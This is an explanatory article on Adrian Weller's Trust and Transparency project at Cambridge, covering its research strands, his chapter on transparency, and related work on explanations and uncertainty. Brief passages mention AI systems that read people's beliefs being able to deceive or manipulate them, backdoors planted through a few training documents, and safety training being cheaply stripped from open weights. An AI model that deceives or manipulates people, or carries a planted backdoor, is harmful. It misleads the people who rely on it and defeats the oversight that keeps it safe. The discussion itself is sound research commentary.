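# Adrian Weller's Trust and Transparency Project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

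## What the project set out to do and who took part

Trust and Transparency is a research project on artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Cambridge, led by the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller. Its aim is to work out how to build AI systems that make decisions people can understand, keep working when conditions change, and give people good reason to trust them. The project is based at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), where philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists study how AI may affect society. Its best-known work is Weller's paper "Transparency: Motivations and Challenges" (2017, extended in 2019), which argues that transparency serves different purposes for different people and can do harm.

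CFI opened in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. The philosopher Huw Price was its first director, and it had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped develop the proposal, was executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the Cambridge Department of Engineering's launch announcement, *The future of intelligence*, he said CFI would build on that centre's work on the dangers of very capable AI and put it in a broader context. Weller's project is at the practical end of CFI's work because it concerns systems already in use.

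Weller held senior roles in finance before he came to the subject. He has a mathematics degree from Trinity College, Cambridge, and a master's and a doctorate in computer science from Columbia University. According to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Adrian Weller*, he joined that group in October 2014 and worked mainly on inference in graphical models, a way of calculating probabilities when many uncertain quantities depend on one another. When he gave the public lecture *Trust Transparency and AI* in October 2018 (Weller, 2018), his host introduced him as the leader of CFI's project on trust and transparency.

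### Why a model's decisions are hard to follow

A model, in machine learning, is a formula that turns an input into an output. Suppose a bank decides on loans from three facts about an applicant: income and debts, both in thousands of pounds, and years at the current address. A simple model might be

score = income − 2 × debts + 3 × years

with a loan for anyone who scores 15 or more. Someone who earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and moved in a year ago scores 30 − 24 + 3 = 9, and the bank refuses. The reason is easy to see. Every £1,000 of debt costs two points, whoever the applicant is, and paying off £3,000 would bring the score up to 15.

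A neural network is a model made of many small units in layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is positive or passes on zero if it isn't. Here is an invented network with just two units:

- first unit = income − 2 × debts, or zero if that is negative
- second unit = debts − 4 × years, or zero if that is negative
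- score = first unit − second unit, with a loan at 1 or more

The same applicant now gets 6 from the first unit and 8 from the second, for a score of −2, and the bank refuses the loan. If the applicant pays off £1,000, the units give 8 and 7, the score rises to 1, and the bank lends. A second applicant earns £20,000, also owes £12,000, and has lived at one address for five years. Both units give zero, so the score is zero and the bank refuses this applicant too. Paying off £1,000 would not change the score, because both units would still give zero. The second applicant would have to pay off £2,500.

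So even with two units there is no single answer to the question of how much debts count. A working network may have many thousands of units, and no person picks the weights: a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit past examples. The project's own description, the Trust & Technology Initiative's *AI trust & transparency*, puts the difficulty in much the same place. Neural networks learn to do a task "without clear mappings to chains of inference" that a human could easily follow. (The Initiative is a Cambridge network of researchers who work on trust and technology.)

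The bank could publish every weight in a large network and the applicant would still learn little, so it helps to distinguish transparency from explanation. Transparency means giving people relevant information about how a system works, which may include its data, its code, its purpose or the grounds for individual decisions. An explanation is an account of why the model behaves as it does, in terms a person can follow.

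A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers how the whole system works. "With £1,000 less debt you would have got the loan" is a local explanation of the first refusal. It is also a counterfactual explanation, meaning that it gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. It is faithful because it accurately conveys what the network does in that case and leaves out nothing important. The same sentence would be false if it were given to the second applicant, or to a regulator as a description of the bank's policy. The local and global explanations were the same for the simple formula, but they differ for a neural network.

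### The three strands

Weller's project had three strands: transparency, reliability and trustworthiness.

The transparency strand addresses the problem of the refused loan. It aims to make the reasons for a system's predictions or decisions interpretable, so that people can follow them. The Trust & Technology Initiative also gives a broader goal of understanding the system's internal processes. The two goals are different, because the loan applicant can learn what would have secured the loan without learning anything about units and weights, while an engineer who understands the units may still be unable to tell the applicant anything useful.

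Reliability concerns how a model performs when the world no longer resembles the examples it learned from. A lending model trained on years of low interest rates will keep producing scores after rates jump, and lenders may be unable to tell from the scores that they have become worthless. The project proposed two approaches. One was to develop methods of learning and inference that come with proofs of accuracy, as in formal verification, the branch of computing that proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The other was for the system to monitor its conditions, detect when they have moved outside the range in which it works, raise an alert and switch to a fallback, which for a bank might be a human loan officer.

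Weller's earlier specialism, graphical models, gives an idea of what a proof of accuracy could look like. A graphical model assigns a positive number f(x) to each possible combination x of its uncertain quantities. The probability of x is f(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of those numbers over all combinations. Just 30 yes-or-no quantities have more than a billion combinations, so researchers have to approximate Z for large models, and even good approximation methods can be badly wrong on hard cases. *Gauged Mini-Bucket Elimination for Approximate Inference*, a 2018 paper by Sungsoo Ahn, Michael Chertkov, Jinwoo Shin and Weller listed by the Cambridge Machine Learning Group, offers a method that gives upper and lower bounds on Z. These bounds also limit the possible values of each probability. If f(x) is 6 and Z is between 10 and 12, the probability of x must be between 0.5 and 0.6, even though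 nobody has computed Z.

The guarantee covers the arithmetic but not whether the model still fits the world. A bank could have perfect bounds on a probability estimated from data on last decade's borrowers. This is presumably why the project wanted monitoring as well as proofs. Monitoring is limited too, because someone must decide in advance which changes the system should look for.

The trustworthiness strand is the most speculative of the three. It starts from studies of people suggesting that a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, may be essential to trust based on empathy. The project proposed that machines able to infer human beliefs and goals might work better with people. According to its own description, the same insight could also allow deception and even manipulation. A lending system that detects that an applicant has misread a question can ask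 it again, but it can also work out which applicants would accept bad terms. Weller's group planned to explore this with psychologists and two other CFI projects, Agents and Persons and Kinds of Intelligence.

The strand's name could mislead, because trustworthiness ordinarily means how far people can reasonably rely on a system, not how far they do. A machine that reads people well could lead them to rely on it more without giving them better reason to. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related distinction in her 2002 Reith Lectures, which the Trust & Technology Initiative excerpted in a 2018 booklet: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." On that view, the reliability strand makes trust unnecessary where it succeeds. The other two strands are for cases where people have no proof and must decide how far to rely on a system from incomplete evidence.

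### The people

Of Weller's collaborators, Umang Bhatt has the clearest tie to the project. According to both the Cambridge Department of Engineering and Bhatt's own website, CFI's "Trust and Transparency Initiative" funded his doctorate with donations from the Leverhulme Trust and from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He was a Student Fellow at CFI from 2019 to 2023, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Umang Bhatt*. He brought training in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University and experience of how companies use explanations from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together industry, academia, government and civil society. By 2026 he was Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, a sister centre of CFI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*.

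Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering, belonged to CFI from the start. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director* (2016) announced his post that January. He was Weller's adviser in the Machine Learning Group and wrote papers with him on interpretability and on fairness. He was linked to the centre as a whole, and the joint papers alone do not show that he had a role in this project.

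Tameem Adel was first author on those two papers, one on making a network's internal numbers readable (2018) and one on reducing discrimination by a model (2019). Adel contributed technical methods and was connected to the project through co-authorship with Weller and Ghahramani.

John Zerilli and Karen Yeung, two collaborators from outside machine learning, have each written with Weller, but co-authorship is not evidence that either held a post at CFI or took part in the project. Zerilli is a philosopher who works on cognitive science, AI and the law, and the Centre for Technomoral Futures in Edinburgh lists him among its researchers in *Our Research*. He and Weller wrote "The Technology", a chapter in the 2020 handbook *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*. Yeung is a legal scholar who has written with Weller on what lawyers and computer scientists each mean by transparency.

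Weller also worked with philosophers linked to CFI. In 2019 he published *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, on whether to build "ethical machines", with Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup and Karina Vold. Cave is now CFI's academic director, and CFI's *Completed Projects* lists Vold as a research fellow from 2017 to 2020 and Nyrup as an associate fellow.

### Which works belong to the project

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) does not sort the publications on Weller's profile by project, so evidence linking a publication to this project has to come from the publication itself. That evidence may be an author's stated affiliation or an acknowledgement of support from the Leverhulme Trust via CFI.

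An affiliation or acknowledgement ties a work to the centre, but the centre has run many projects, so the subject has to fit as well. *Mapping Intelligence* (2017), which Weller wrote with a large group that included Cave, Price and other CFI researchers, proposes an atlas of human, animal and machine intelligence, a subject much closer to the Kinds of Intelligence project than to his own. Weller's name alone is even weaker evidence. He is one of 13 authors of *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2021), which presents a way to run transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with less computation and has no evident connection with any of the three strands. Where the subject fits but there is no affiliation or acknowledgement, the work is best described as related work by the same people.

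CFI can claim at most partial credit for the interview study *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), which Bhatt wrote with Weller and eight others. The study concerns the same question that Bhatt pursued at the Partnership on AI. His fellowship there (2019–2020) overlapped with his CFI scholarship (2019–2023), according to *Umang Bhatt*, a profile from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

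### The project's status in 2026

It is hard to say whether the project is still running. The Centre for Science and Policy's undated profile, *Professor Adrian Weller*, lists him as its current leader, but also as Programme Director for AI at The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. By March 2026, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's profile, *Adrian Weller*, listed that post as a former one, so the first profile may be out of date. In September 2025, CFI's archive of completed projects included Agents and Persons, one of the project's two intended partners, but not Trust and Transparency. This is weak evidence that the project continues, because such archives are often out of date.

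CFI now groups its research into programmes, and Weller directs the one on Trust and Society. The project may well be part of that programme, since they share a theme and a leader, but CFI's profile of Weller lists the project without assigning it to a programme. In 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Adrian Weller* still listed him as a CFI programme director. Cambridge launched the Institute in November 2023, and it houses CFI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. Weller is also a Director of Research in Machine Learning at Cambridge and holds a Turing AI Fellowship for trustworthy machine learning. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI describes him as head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Turing Institute.

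## The paper "Transparency: Motivations and Challenges"

*Transparency: Motivations and Challenges* is a chapter in a 2019 book on explainable AI. It extends Weller's *Challenges for Transparency*, a short 2017 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning in Sydney, and adds sections on selective disclosure and on experts whose clients watch them work.

The chapter lists CFI among Weller's affiliations and acknowledges support from the Leverhulme Trust through the centre, so it belongs to the project. Its main claim is that transparency is often a means to other goals, such as safety or fairness. Whether transparency helps depends on who gets the information and how they use it.

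### Eight types of transparency

Weller divides the people involved with an AI system into developers, who build it; deployers, who own and release it; and users. He then lists eight possible purposes of transparency.

| Type | Purpose | Audience | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See what is working well or badly, to debug or improve the system | Developer | Society |
| 2 | Get a sense of what the system does and why, to predict its behaviour in new circumstances and build trust | User | Society |
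| 3 | Become comfortable with the system's strengths and limits | General public | Society |
| 4 | Learn the reason for one decision, check it and perhaps challenge it | User | Society |
| 5 | Audit a decision in detail, particularly after something goes wrong | Expert, such as a regulator | Society |
| 6 | Monitor and test for safety | Not stated, presumably testers | Society |
| 7 | Feel comfortable with a decision and keep using the system | User | Deployer |
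| 8 | Take some action, such as buying a product | User | Deployer |

Weller expects types 1 to 6 to be broadly good for society, as marked in the last column, only if the explanations are faithful, which includes hiding no important details. He compares this to the courtroom promise to tell the whole truth, and he considers testing for faithfulness an open problem. A more faithful explanation may be harder to follow.

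Types 7 and 8 are suspect because the deployer benefits from the explanation's effect on the user. The deployer therefore has a reason to give whichever explanation best produces that effect, which may not be a faithful one. Even a faithful explanation does not fully protect the user because, as Weller points out, a deployer can choose among many faithful explanations.

For example, the first applicant refused by the bank's two-unit network, described earlier, would have got the loan with £1,000 less debt, £3,000 more income, or nine more months at the same address. All three statements are true, but a bank that sells debt advice might mention only the debt, even though waiting would cost the applicant nothing.

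The definition doesn't specify which details are important, so we can't use it to decide whether the bank hid important details and therefore gave an unfaithful explanation. It is also hard to tell from outside what an explanation is for, since the same sentence on a screen could be meant to produce trust (type 2) or comfort (type 7).

### How to tell whether an explanation is good

Even an honest deployer would have trouble judging its own explanations. Weller illustrates this with a photograph of a beagle. A classifier labels the photograph "beagle", and a separate algorithm cuts out the part of the image that it estimates led to the label. Including the dog's legs would improve the cut-out only if the classifier relied on them.

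Asking people which parts of a dog matter doesn't reveal what a classifier uses, because it may rely on something else. Weller gives the example of a system that reliably tells wolves from huskies in its test pictures, but may do so by detecting snow in the background. Most people would circle the animal, even though a faithful explanation would identify the snow if that is what the system uses. The goal is to find a small region that contains most of the information the classifier uses, and researchers have proposed several competing ways to measure this.

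Weller himself proposes giving the receiver a limited amount of information and measuring whether they then do some task better, which avoids the question of what they have understood. He suggests this first for one machine explaining something to another, and then for people. His example is the advice "try to control the center", which helps a beginner at chess. The results of the beginner's games are enough to show whether the advice worked.

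This test would catch empty explanations, since they don't improve anyone's performance, but it would miss some unfaithful ones. For example, "control the center" may help a beginner win at chess even if it poorly explains why a chess program chose a particular move. So the test is more useful to a developer who wants to fix a system, or an applicant who wants a loan, than to a regulator who needs to know how the system actually reached its decision.

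### When true information makes everyone worse off

In Weller's most striking example, everyone gets the same true information and is worse off as a result, even though there are no bad explanations and no manipulation. The example is a version of Braess' paradox, a 1968 result about road traffic, with numbers from the mathematician Frank Kelly.

Six cars travel from s to t, either through u or through v. The delay on each road depends on x, the number of cars on it:

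- s to u, and v to t: 10x
- u to t, and s to v: x + 50

With three cars on each route, every driver takes 10 × 3 + (3 + 50) = 83. Nobody wants to change, because a driver who switched would be the fourth car on the other route and would take 94.

Now all the drivers learn of an existing road from u to v, with a delay of x + 10. One driver who used to go s–u–t tries s–u–v–t instead and takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, a saving of 2. But this driver is the fourth on the road from v to t, so the three who go s–v–t take 53 + 40 = 93. One of them can cut this to 92 by also using the road from u to v, and then everyone takes 92.

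| | s–u–t | s–v–t | s–u–v–t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the road | 3 cars, 83 each | 3 cars, 83 each | none |
| One driver uses it | 2 cars, 82 each | 3 cars, 93 each | 1 car, 81 |
| Nobody can gain by switching | 2 cars, 92 each | 2 cars, 92 each | 2 cars, 92 each |

The drivers don't switch back because none of them would gain by doing so alone. If one of the two on the new road returned to s–u–t, the road from s to u would still have four cars and a travel time of 40, and the road from u to t would have three cars and a travel time of 53, for a total of 93. Returning to s–v–t would also give 93, and any other switch would give 103. All six drivers would be better off if none of them used the new road, but then any one of them could cut their own travel time by 2 by taking it.

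Kelly's second version, which Weller also reports, separates the effect of the information from the effect of the road. Everyone knows about the road, but on half of all days roadworks add 30 to its delay. Drivers who don't know whether there are roadworks expect a delay of x + 25, which isn't worth it, so they stay on the old routes and take 83. If they get an accurate report every morning, they take 83 on days with roadworks and 92 on clear days, or 87.5 on average.

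Weller then asks what happens if only a few drivers know about the road from u to v. With the delays above, those few gain a lot and everyone else loses slightly. He changes the delays so that the roads from s to u and from v to t can each take slightly more than three cars with no added delay. Suppose each car stands for 1,000 vehicles, and those two roads can each take another 100 with no added delay. If only 100 drivers know about the road from u to v, their travel time is about 70. The other 5,900 have a travel time of just under 83, a little less than before, because the 100 have left the longer roads and delay nobody on the short ones. If all 6,000 know, everyone's travel time is nearly 92.

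So a map company could give a few customers faster routes and correctly say that it had helped everybody. Weller doesn't decide whether this is better than an equal outcome in which everyone does worse, but he suggests that choosing those customers at random might make it fair.

One network with well-chosen numbers proves that this kind of harm is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) worked out in which networks drivers who learn of more roads can end up worse off themselves. This can't happen, whatever the delays, if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses, or if the network is a chain of such networks. In any other network, some set of delays will produce the harm.

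Several separate roads between two towns are therefore safe, but Weller's network is not, because Acemoglu and colleagues treat roads as two-way. The road between u and v then also opens a route s–v–u–t, so s–u–t shares all its roads with other routes. They also prove that when news gives every driver complete knowledge, more networks are safe, namely all those in which no two routes use a road in opposite directions. Weller's network does not meet this condition either.

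Acemoglu and colleagues rightly conclude that the harm is hard to rule out in practice, because few real networks meet their stricter condition. But for networks that do not meet it, they prove only that some delays cause harm. The delays on actual roads may or may not be among them. They also prove that differences in what drivers know make the worst case no worse than in standard traffic models.

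The harm also depends on people getting in each other's way. A bank that tells one applicant to pay off £1,000 does not hinder other applicants. The road example matters more when information reaches many people who compete for something limited. For a bank, a more likely problem is what Weller calls gaming, where applicants who know every detail of a formula can improve their scores without becoming better borrowers. He lists gaming among the drawbacks of publishing all the code and data behind a government system, along with lost privacy and a weaker incentive to develop new software.

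### Empty reasons and well-meant lies

Weller illustrates how type 7 could go wrong with a psychology experiment in which researchers asked people at a library copier to let them go first. He reports that 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason. He worries that deployers could soothe users with equally empty explanations.

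Those figures come from half of the experiment. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports that the size of the favour also varied. It was small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if the researcher had more.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
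| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For the large favour, the empty reason did nothing. Langer and colleagues had predicted this. They thought that people respond to the form of a familiar request out of habit, and start to attend to its content once saying yes takes some effort. (They also didn't approach anyone when there was a line at the machine, so Weller's picture of researchers jumping the line at a busy copier isn't quite right.)

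The groups were tiny, and the famous effect depends on five people. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) gives the 33-percentage-point gap a standard error, a rough measure of how far chance could move a result, of 14 points. The evidence that the empty reason works better for small favours than for large ones is even weaker. The post also quotes the abstract of *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication in which Folkes used somewhat different wording and failed to reproduce the original result in groups of 42 and 96 people.

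If the original pattern does hold, the worry applies mainly to low-stakes decisions. Someone deciding whether to click on a recommended product might not notice an empty reason, but someone who has been denied a loan or parole probably would, because they have a lot at stake.

Weller also doubts that trust always depends on honesty. He cites Levine and Schweitzer (2015). *Prosocial lies* tested lies that benefit the person who hears them. In one experiment, 125 participants each heard about a coin flip from a partner. Telling the truth earned the partner $2 and the participant nothing, while lying earned the partner $1.75 and the participant $1. Participants were then more willing to entrust money to partners who had lied than to those who had told the truth.

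But the honest partners were also the selfish ones. When Levine and Schweitzer varied honesty and kindness separately, kindness raised trust and lying had no effect. In their last experiment, participants chose whether to rely on a partner's word or check it, and well-meant lies reduced trust. Weller omits this result, though it is the most relevant one for AI, because accepting an explanation means relying on someone's word.

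### Judging by results

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the economist Andrea Prat (2005) gives a reason to look at what an expert achieves rather than what the expert does. The paper's abstract example can be retold as a story about fund managers. A share is equally likely to rise or fall. Able managers always recognise a coming rise but can only guess when a fall is coming, and poor managers guess every time. Half of all managers are able, and no manager knows which kind they are.

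If the client sees only whether each decision was right, managers do best by following their own judgement, and they are right five times in eight. If the client also sees the decision, selling becomes risky, because an able manager never sells a share that then rises. A single mistake of that kind shows the client that the manager lacks ability. Managers can avoid that risk by always buying, but then they are right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about their ability.

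Weller notes that Prat's idea might explain why American pension funds did worse in the stock market than mutual funds, since pension fund managers have to explain their strategies to clients in much more detail. By the same logic, a loan officer whose boss reviews every departure from a model's score may stop departing from it. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that watching only results can also lead to worse decisions when one kind of mistake does more harm than another.

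Weller makes a similar case for judging machines by results. He argues that people mostly want self-driving cars to be safe, even though they often call transparency essential, and that effort spent on fully understanding the cars might do more good if spent directly on safety. He thinks it may make sense to go ahead without full transparency if a car passes tests like those for aircraft autopilots and accidents are extremely rare in practice. He asks whether full transparency with many deaths a year is preferable to less transparency with fewer deaths.

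The answer is obvious if the number of deaths is known, but nobody knows it before a system is in wide use. Tests cover only the conditions that the testers thought of. The wolf and husky classifier would have passed its tests too, and only an explanation revealed that it was relying on snow. Understanding how a system works is therefore a useful check on the tests, at least until the system has a long record on real roads.

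### Later work on trust and openness

Weller returned to the subject in Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, a review that also acknowledges support from the Leverhulme Trust via CFI. It places people's attitudes to AI on a scale. At one end, people reject a system's advice even when it is good, and at the other, they stop checking it. The ideal is in the middle, where they stay vigilant. Zerilli and colleagues think transparency may be crucial for keeping people vigilant, but explanations may not be the best form of it. Users may get more from knowing how confident a system is and how well it usually performs.

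Later experiments give this mixed support at best. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency helped people use an automated system more accurately, but information about the system's confidence did not. Transparency also raised trust ratings, but only when the system didn't display its confidence. According to *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity*, some earlier studies found that transparency raises trust in AI, some found no link, and others found that it raises trust up to a point and then lowers it.

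The wider debate has moved to language models, where transparency can mean publishing the model itself. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) use the history of computer security to argue for openness. They argue that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and that systems get safer when outsiders can find flaws and developers fix them.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, doubt that this carries over. They consider models whose developers publish everything, including the weights, training data and code. Users of open-source software can rebuild a program from its code and check that the result matches, but users of a language model can't do this in practice, because training is expensive and gives slightly different weights each time. They also can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a developer can plant with a few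 documents in a vast set of training data. So they still have to trust the developer, which openness was supposed to make unnecessary.

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training. Zingg and colleagues grant that openness benefits users, who can adapt an open model and can't have it taken away. They conclude that no level of openness is always best, and that developers and users should consider weights, data and code separately. Much of their disagreement with Hall and colleagues is about repairing flaws. Finding flaws in public is useful when developers can fix them, but there is still no cheap and reliable way to fix them in language models.

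## Studies of how to explain AI systems and who receives the explanations

In his chapter, Weller set out what explanations are for, but not how to produce them or who receives them in practice. He and his colleagues studied those questions in two technical papers and an interview study, all partly funded through CFI.

### Making a network's internal numbers readable

A neural network turns its input into a list of internal numbers, called a representation, before it produces an output. These numbers are usually hard to read because each one mixes several properties of the input. Researchers can train a network to be both accurate and readable, but this can reduce accuracy and doesn't help with networks that are already trained. Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, looked for a way to make an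 existing representation readable without changing the network.

Suppose a network represents a handwritten digit by two numbers. The first is the thickness of the stroke plus its slant, and the second is the thickness minus the slant. A digit with thickness 5 and slant 1 is then represented by 6 and 4, and neither number means much by itself. But half their sum is 5, the thickness, and half their difference is 1, the slant. Adding and subtracting the 5 and the 1 gives back exactly 6 and 4.

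The method finds a translation of this kind automatically, even when it is far more complicated:

1. Take a trained network and collect its representation z of each input. In the main experiments this was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them.
2. Label a small share of the inputs with properties that people understand, such as which digit an image shows and how thick the stroke is.
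3. Pass z through a chain of small reversible transformations to get a new list of numbers, z\*. Each step has the form z + u × h(w·z + b), where h is a fixed curve and training sets u, w and b.
4. Adjust the steps until a simple weighted sum of the numbers in z\* predicts the labels. Unlabelled inputs help too, because the method treats their missing labels as unknowns to estimate.

The translation is reversible, so z can be recovered from z\*, and the original network keeps its accuracy because it still runs on z. Reversibility also means that z\* can't contain any information that z lacks. For example, if the network has discarded the slant of a digit, the translation can't restore it.

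Adel and colleagues compared this "lens" with a second method of their own, which trains a representation from scratch to be both accurate and readable, and with an earlier method called InfoGAN. To compute their score, they find the most informative number in the representation for each labelled property and measure how well a linear rule predicts the property from that number.

| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Computer-drawn chairs |
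|---|---|---|---|
| Lens on a trained network | 95.2% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Trained for both aims from scratch | 89.8% | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| InfoGAN | 83.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

The lens did best on the digits, where the existing representation was rich. The second method did better on the other two datasets, probably because it could use the images to get information that the representation lacked. The tradeoff was a worse fit to new images, as one would expect. Its log-likelihood (higher is better) was −194.8 on the house numbers, against −189.5 for the lens, though the two were nearly equal on the digits.

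These scores somewhat favor both methods, since they measure the same linear relationship that the methods train for. Nobody tested whether people found the results easier to understand. The network also may not use the information we can read from a representation. For the autoencoder, Adel and colleagues partly addressed this by changing one number and rebuilding the image. When they varied the number representing the digit and held the one for thickness fixed, they got all ten digits at roughly the same thickness.

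The only result for a classifier was preliminary and came from one layer and three pictures of rotated digits. Two of the digits were at similar angles, and their representations looked alike only after the translation. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) later applied a similar reversible translation to existing image classifiers and generators, and let users define a property by sketching just two images.

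### Explaining why a model is unsure

One aim of the project's reliability strand was for systems to detect cases they could not handle reliably and pass them to a person, who then has to work out what is odd about the case. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) tried to make this easier with Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that looks for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the model confident.

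They worked mainly with Bayesian neural networks, which keep many sets of weights that fit the training data (300 sets for images of digits) and average the predictions from each set. These predictions tend to differ for inputs unlike anything in the data, such as a loan applicant who resembles no past customer. Predictions can also be uncertain because the data are noisy, as when some past applicants repaid their loans and others with identical forms did not. More data of the same kind would reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

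The obvious way to find a change is to push the input in the direction that lowers the uncertainty fastest. With a picture of a digit, the result looks like noise, even though the network's uncertainty is now low. The paper's equivalent example is telling people that they would have been approved for a loan if their age had been −10.

CLUE avoids this by searching through the short codes of a variational autoencoder, which turns each code z into an input g(z) that resembles the training data. It looks for the code with the lowest value of

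L(z) = H(g(z)) + λ × |g(z) − x₀|

Here x₀ is the original input, H is the model's uncertainty, the bars add up the sizes of all the changes, and λ sets how much changes count. (A further term can penalise changes to the prediction, but the main experiments left it out.)

Suppose λ is 1 and the original input has an uncertainty of 0.9. One candidate lowers the uncertainty to 0.1 but needs changes of 0.5, for a total of 0.6. Another lowers it only to 0.3 but needs changes of 0.1, for a total of 0.4, so it ranks higher under CLUE. The search starts from the code for the original input and takes at most 35 small steps.

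In one example, a network's classification of a handwritten digit is uncertain. CLUE redraws the lower part to produce a plausible digit that the network classifies with confidence. Comparing the two images shows which strokes to add or remove. Feature importance methods can't identify a missing stroke because they only score what is already in the image.

Another example uses COMPAS, a dataset about whether American defendants reoffend. The network's prediction was uncertain for a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one earlier conviction. It became confident when the charge was changed to a misdemeanour and the conviction was removed, but also when the defendant was changed to a man aged 25 to 45. The second change is useless as advice to her, but a data scientist could learn from it that the training data contain too few women like her.

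Antorán and colleagues first tested CLUE on artificial data, for which they knew the true uncertainty. In ten comparisons of how much uncertainty each method removed and how large a change it needed, CLUE was best in four and tied in one. A rival method they had adapted from earlier work also won four. CLUE did best on images, which have hundreds of pixels, and the rival did best on a dataset with only four features. CLUE did better when they measured how realistic the changed inputs were, with six wins and a tie in the published figures, though they count eight in the text.

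The user study gave a much clearer result. Forty graduate students in machine learning, ten for each version of the survey, answered 18 questions about reoffending and law students' performance. Each question showed one case where the model was unsure and one where it was confident, and asked whether the model would be confident about a third. The versions differed only in the source of the confident case.

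| Source of the confident case | All questions | Model confident about third case | Model unsure about third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% correct | 71% | 96% |
| Similar real case picked by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random real case | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Fastest drop in uncertainty | 53% | 21% | 93% |

Nearly all of CLUE's advantage came from the questions (ten, judging by the percentages) where the model was confident about the third case. With the other versions, students mostly answered "unsure", probably because a volunteer had matched each unsure case to a similar third case. Always answering "confident" would have scored 56%, more than students who saw the fastest-drop examples scored.

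CLUE helped these students predict when a model would be confident, but the study doesn't show that doctors or loan officers would make better decisions with it. If the autoencoder is too simple, CLUE highlights whatever the autoencoder can't reproduce, which may be unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

A more basic problem for the reliability strand is that people use CLUE only when the model is uncertain. In their experiments, Antorán and colleagues applied it to roughly the 20% of cases with the highest uncertainty. If a lending model stayed confident after interest rates jumped, its predictions would never be selected for a CLUE explanation.

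A single CLUE may also miss some of the reasons for the uncertainty. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extended the method to produce different explanations for one input and a global summary that practitioners can use to audit a model.

### Who receives explanations in practice

A few months before the CLUE paper, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reported on how organisations use explanations in practice. It was based on interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations.

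About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They wanted help finding out why a model does badly on certain inputs and noticing when new data drift from the training data. Some also needed to justify decisions to customers or get models through the internal audits that financial regulators require.

Bhatt and colleagues asked the other thirty or so people, who came from about twenty organisations, how they had used explanations. Around half were researchers or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

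By far the most common method was feature importance, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The most common kind of score was the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for sharing out the winnings of a team. The two-unit loan network described earlier shows how it works. It gave a score of −2 to an applicant with debts of £12,000 and one year at the same address. Compare someone with the same income, debts of £10,000 and three years at the same address, who scores 10. To share out the difference of 12, change one fact at a time, in both orders:

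| Order | Effect of debts | Effect of years |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 10 to 6, or −4 | 6 to −2, or −8 |
| Years first | 4 to −2, or −6 | 10 to 4, or −6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −5 | −7 |

The bank could then say that time at the address accounted for 58% of the difference and debts for 42%. This is accurate, but the applicant still wouldn't know that paying off £1,000 would be enough to get the loan. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra feature, so in practice organisations use approximations.

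One company produced percentages like these for lenders. Risk analysts and loan officers saw them, and customer support staff could use them, but applicants didn't see them. This was typical, as none of the eight selected uses of explanations that Bhatt and colleagues list was for the people affected by the decisions. Five were for engineers, and three were for experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Six of the eight were based on feature importance, and no interviewee reported deploying a global explanation.

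Engineers mainly used explanations for debugging. Those at a company that analysed video of drivers' faces found that a detector of raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people's cheeks rise when they smile. This explanation was useful to the engineers but probably wouldn't be to a driver.

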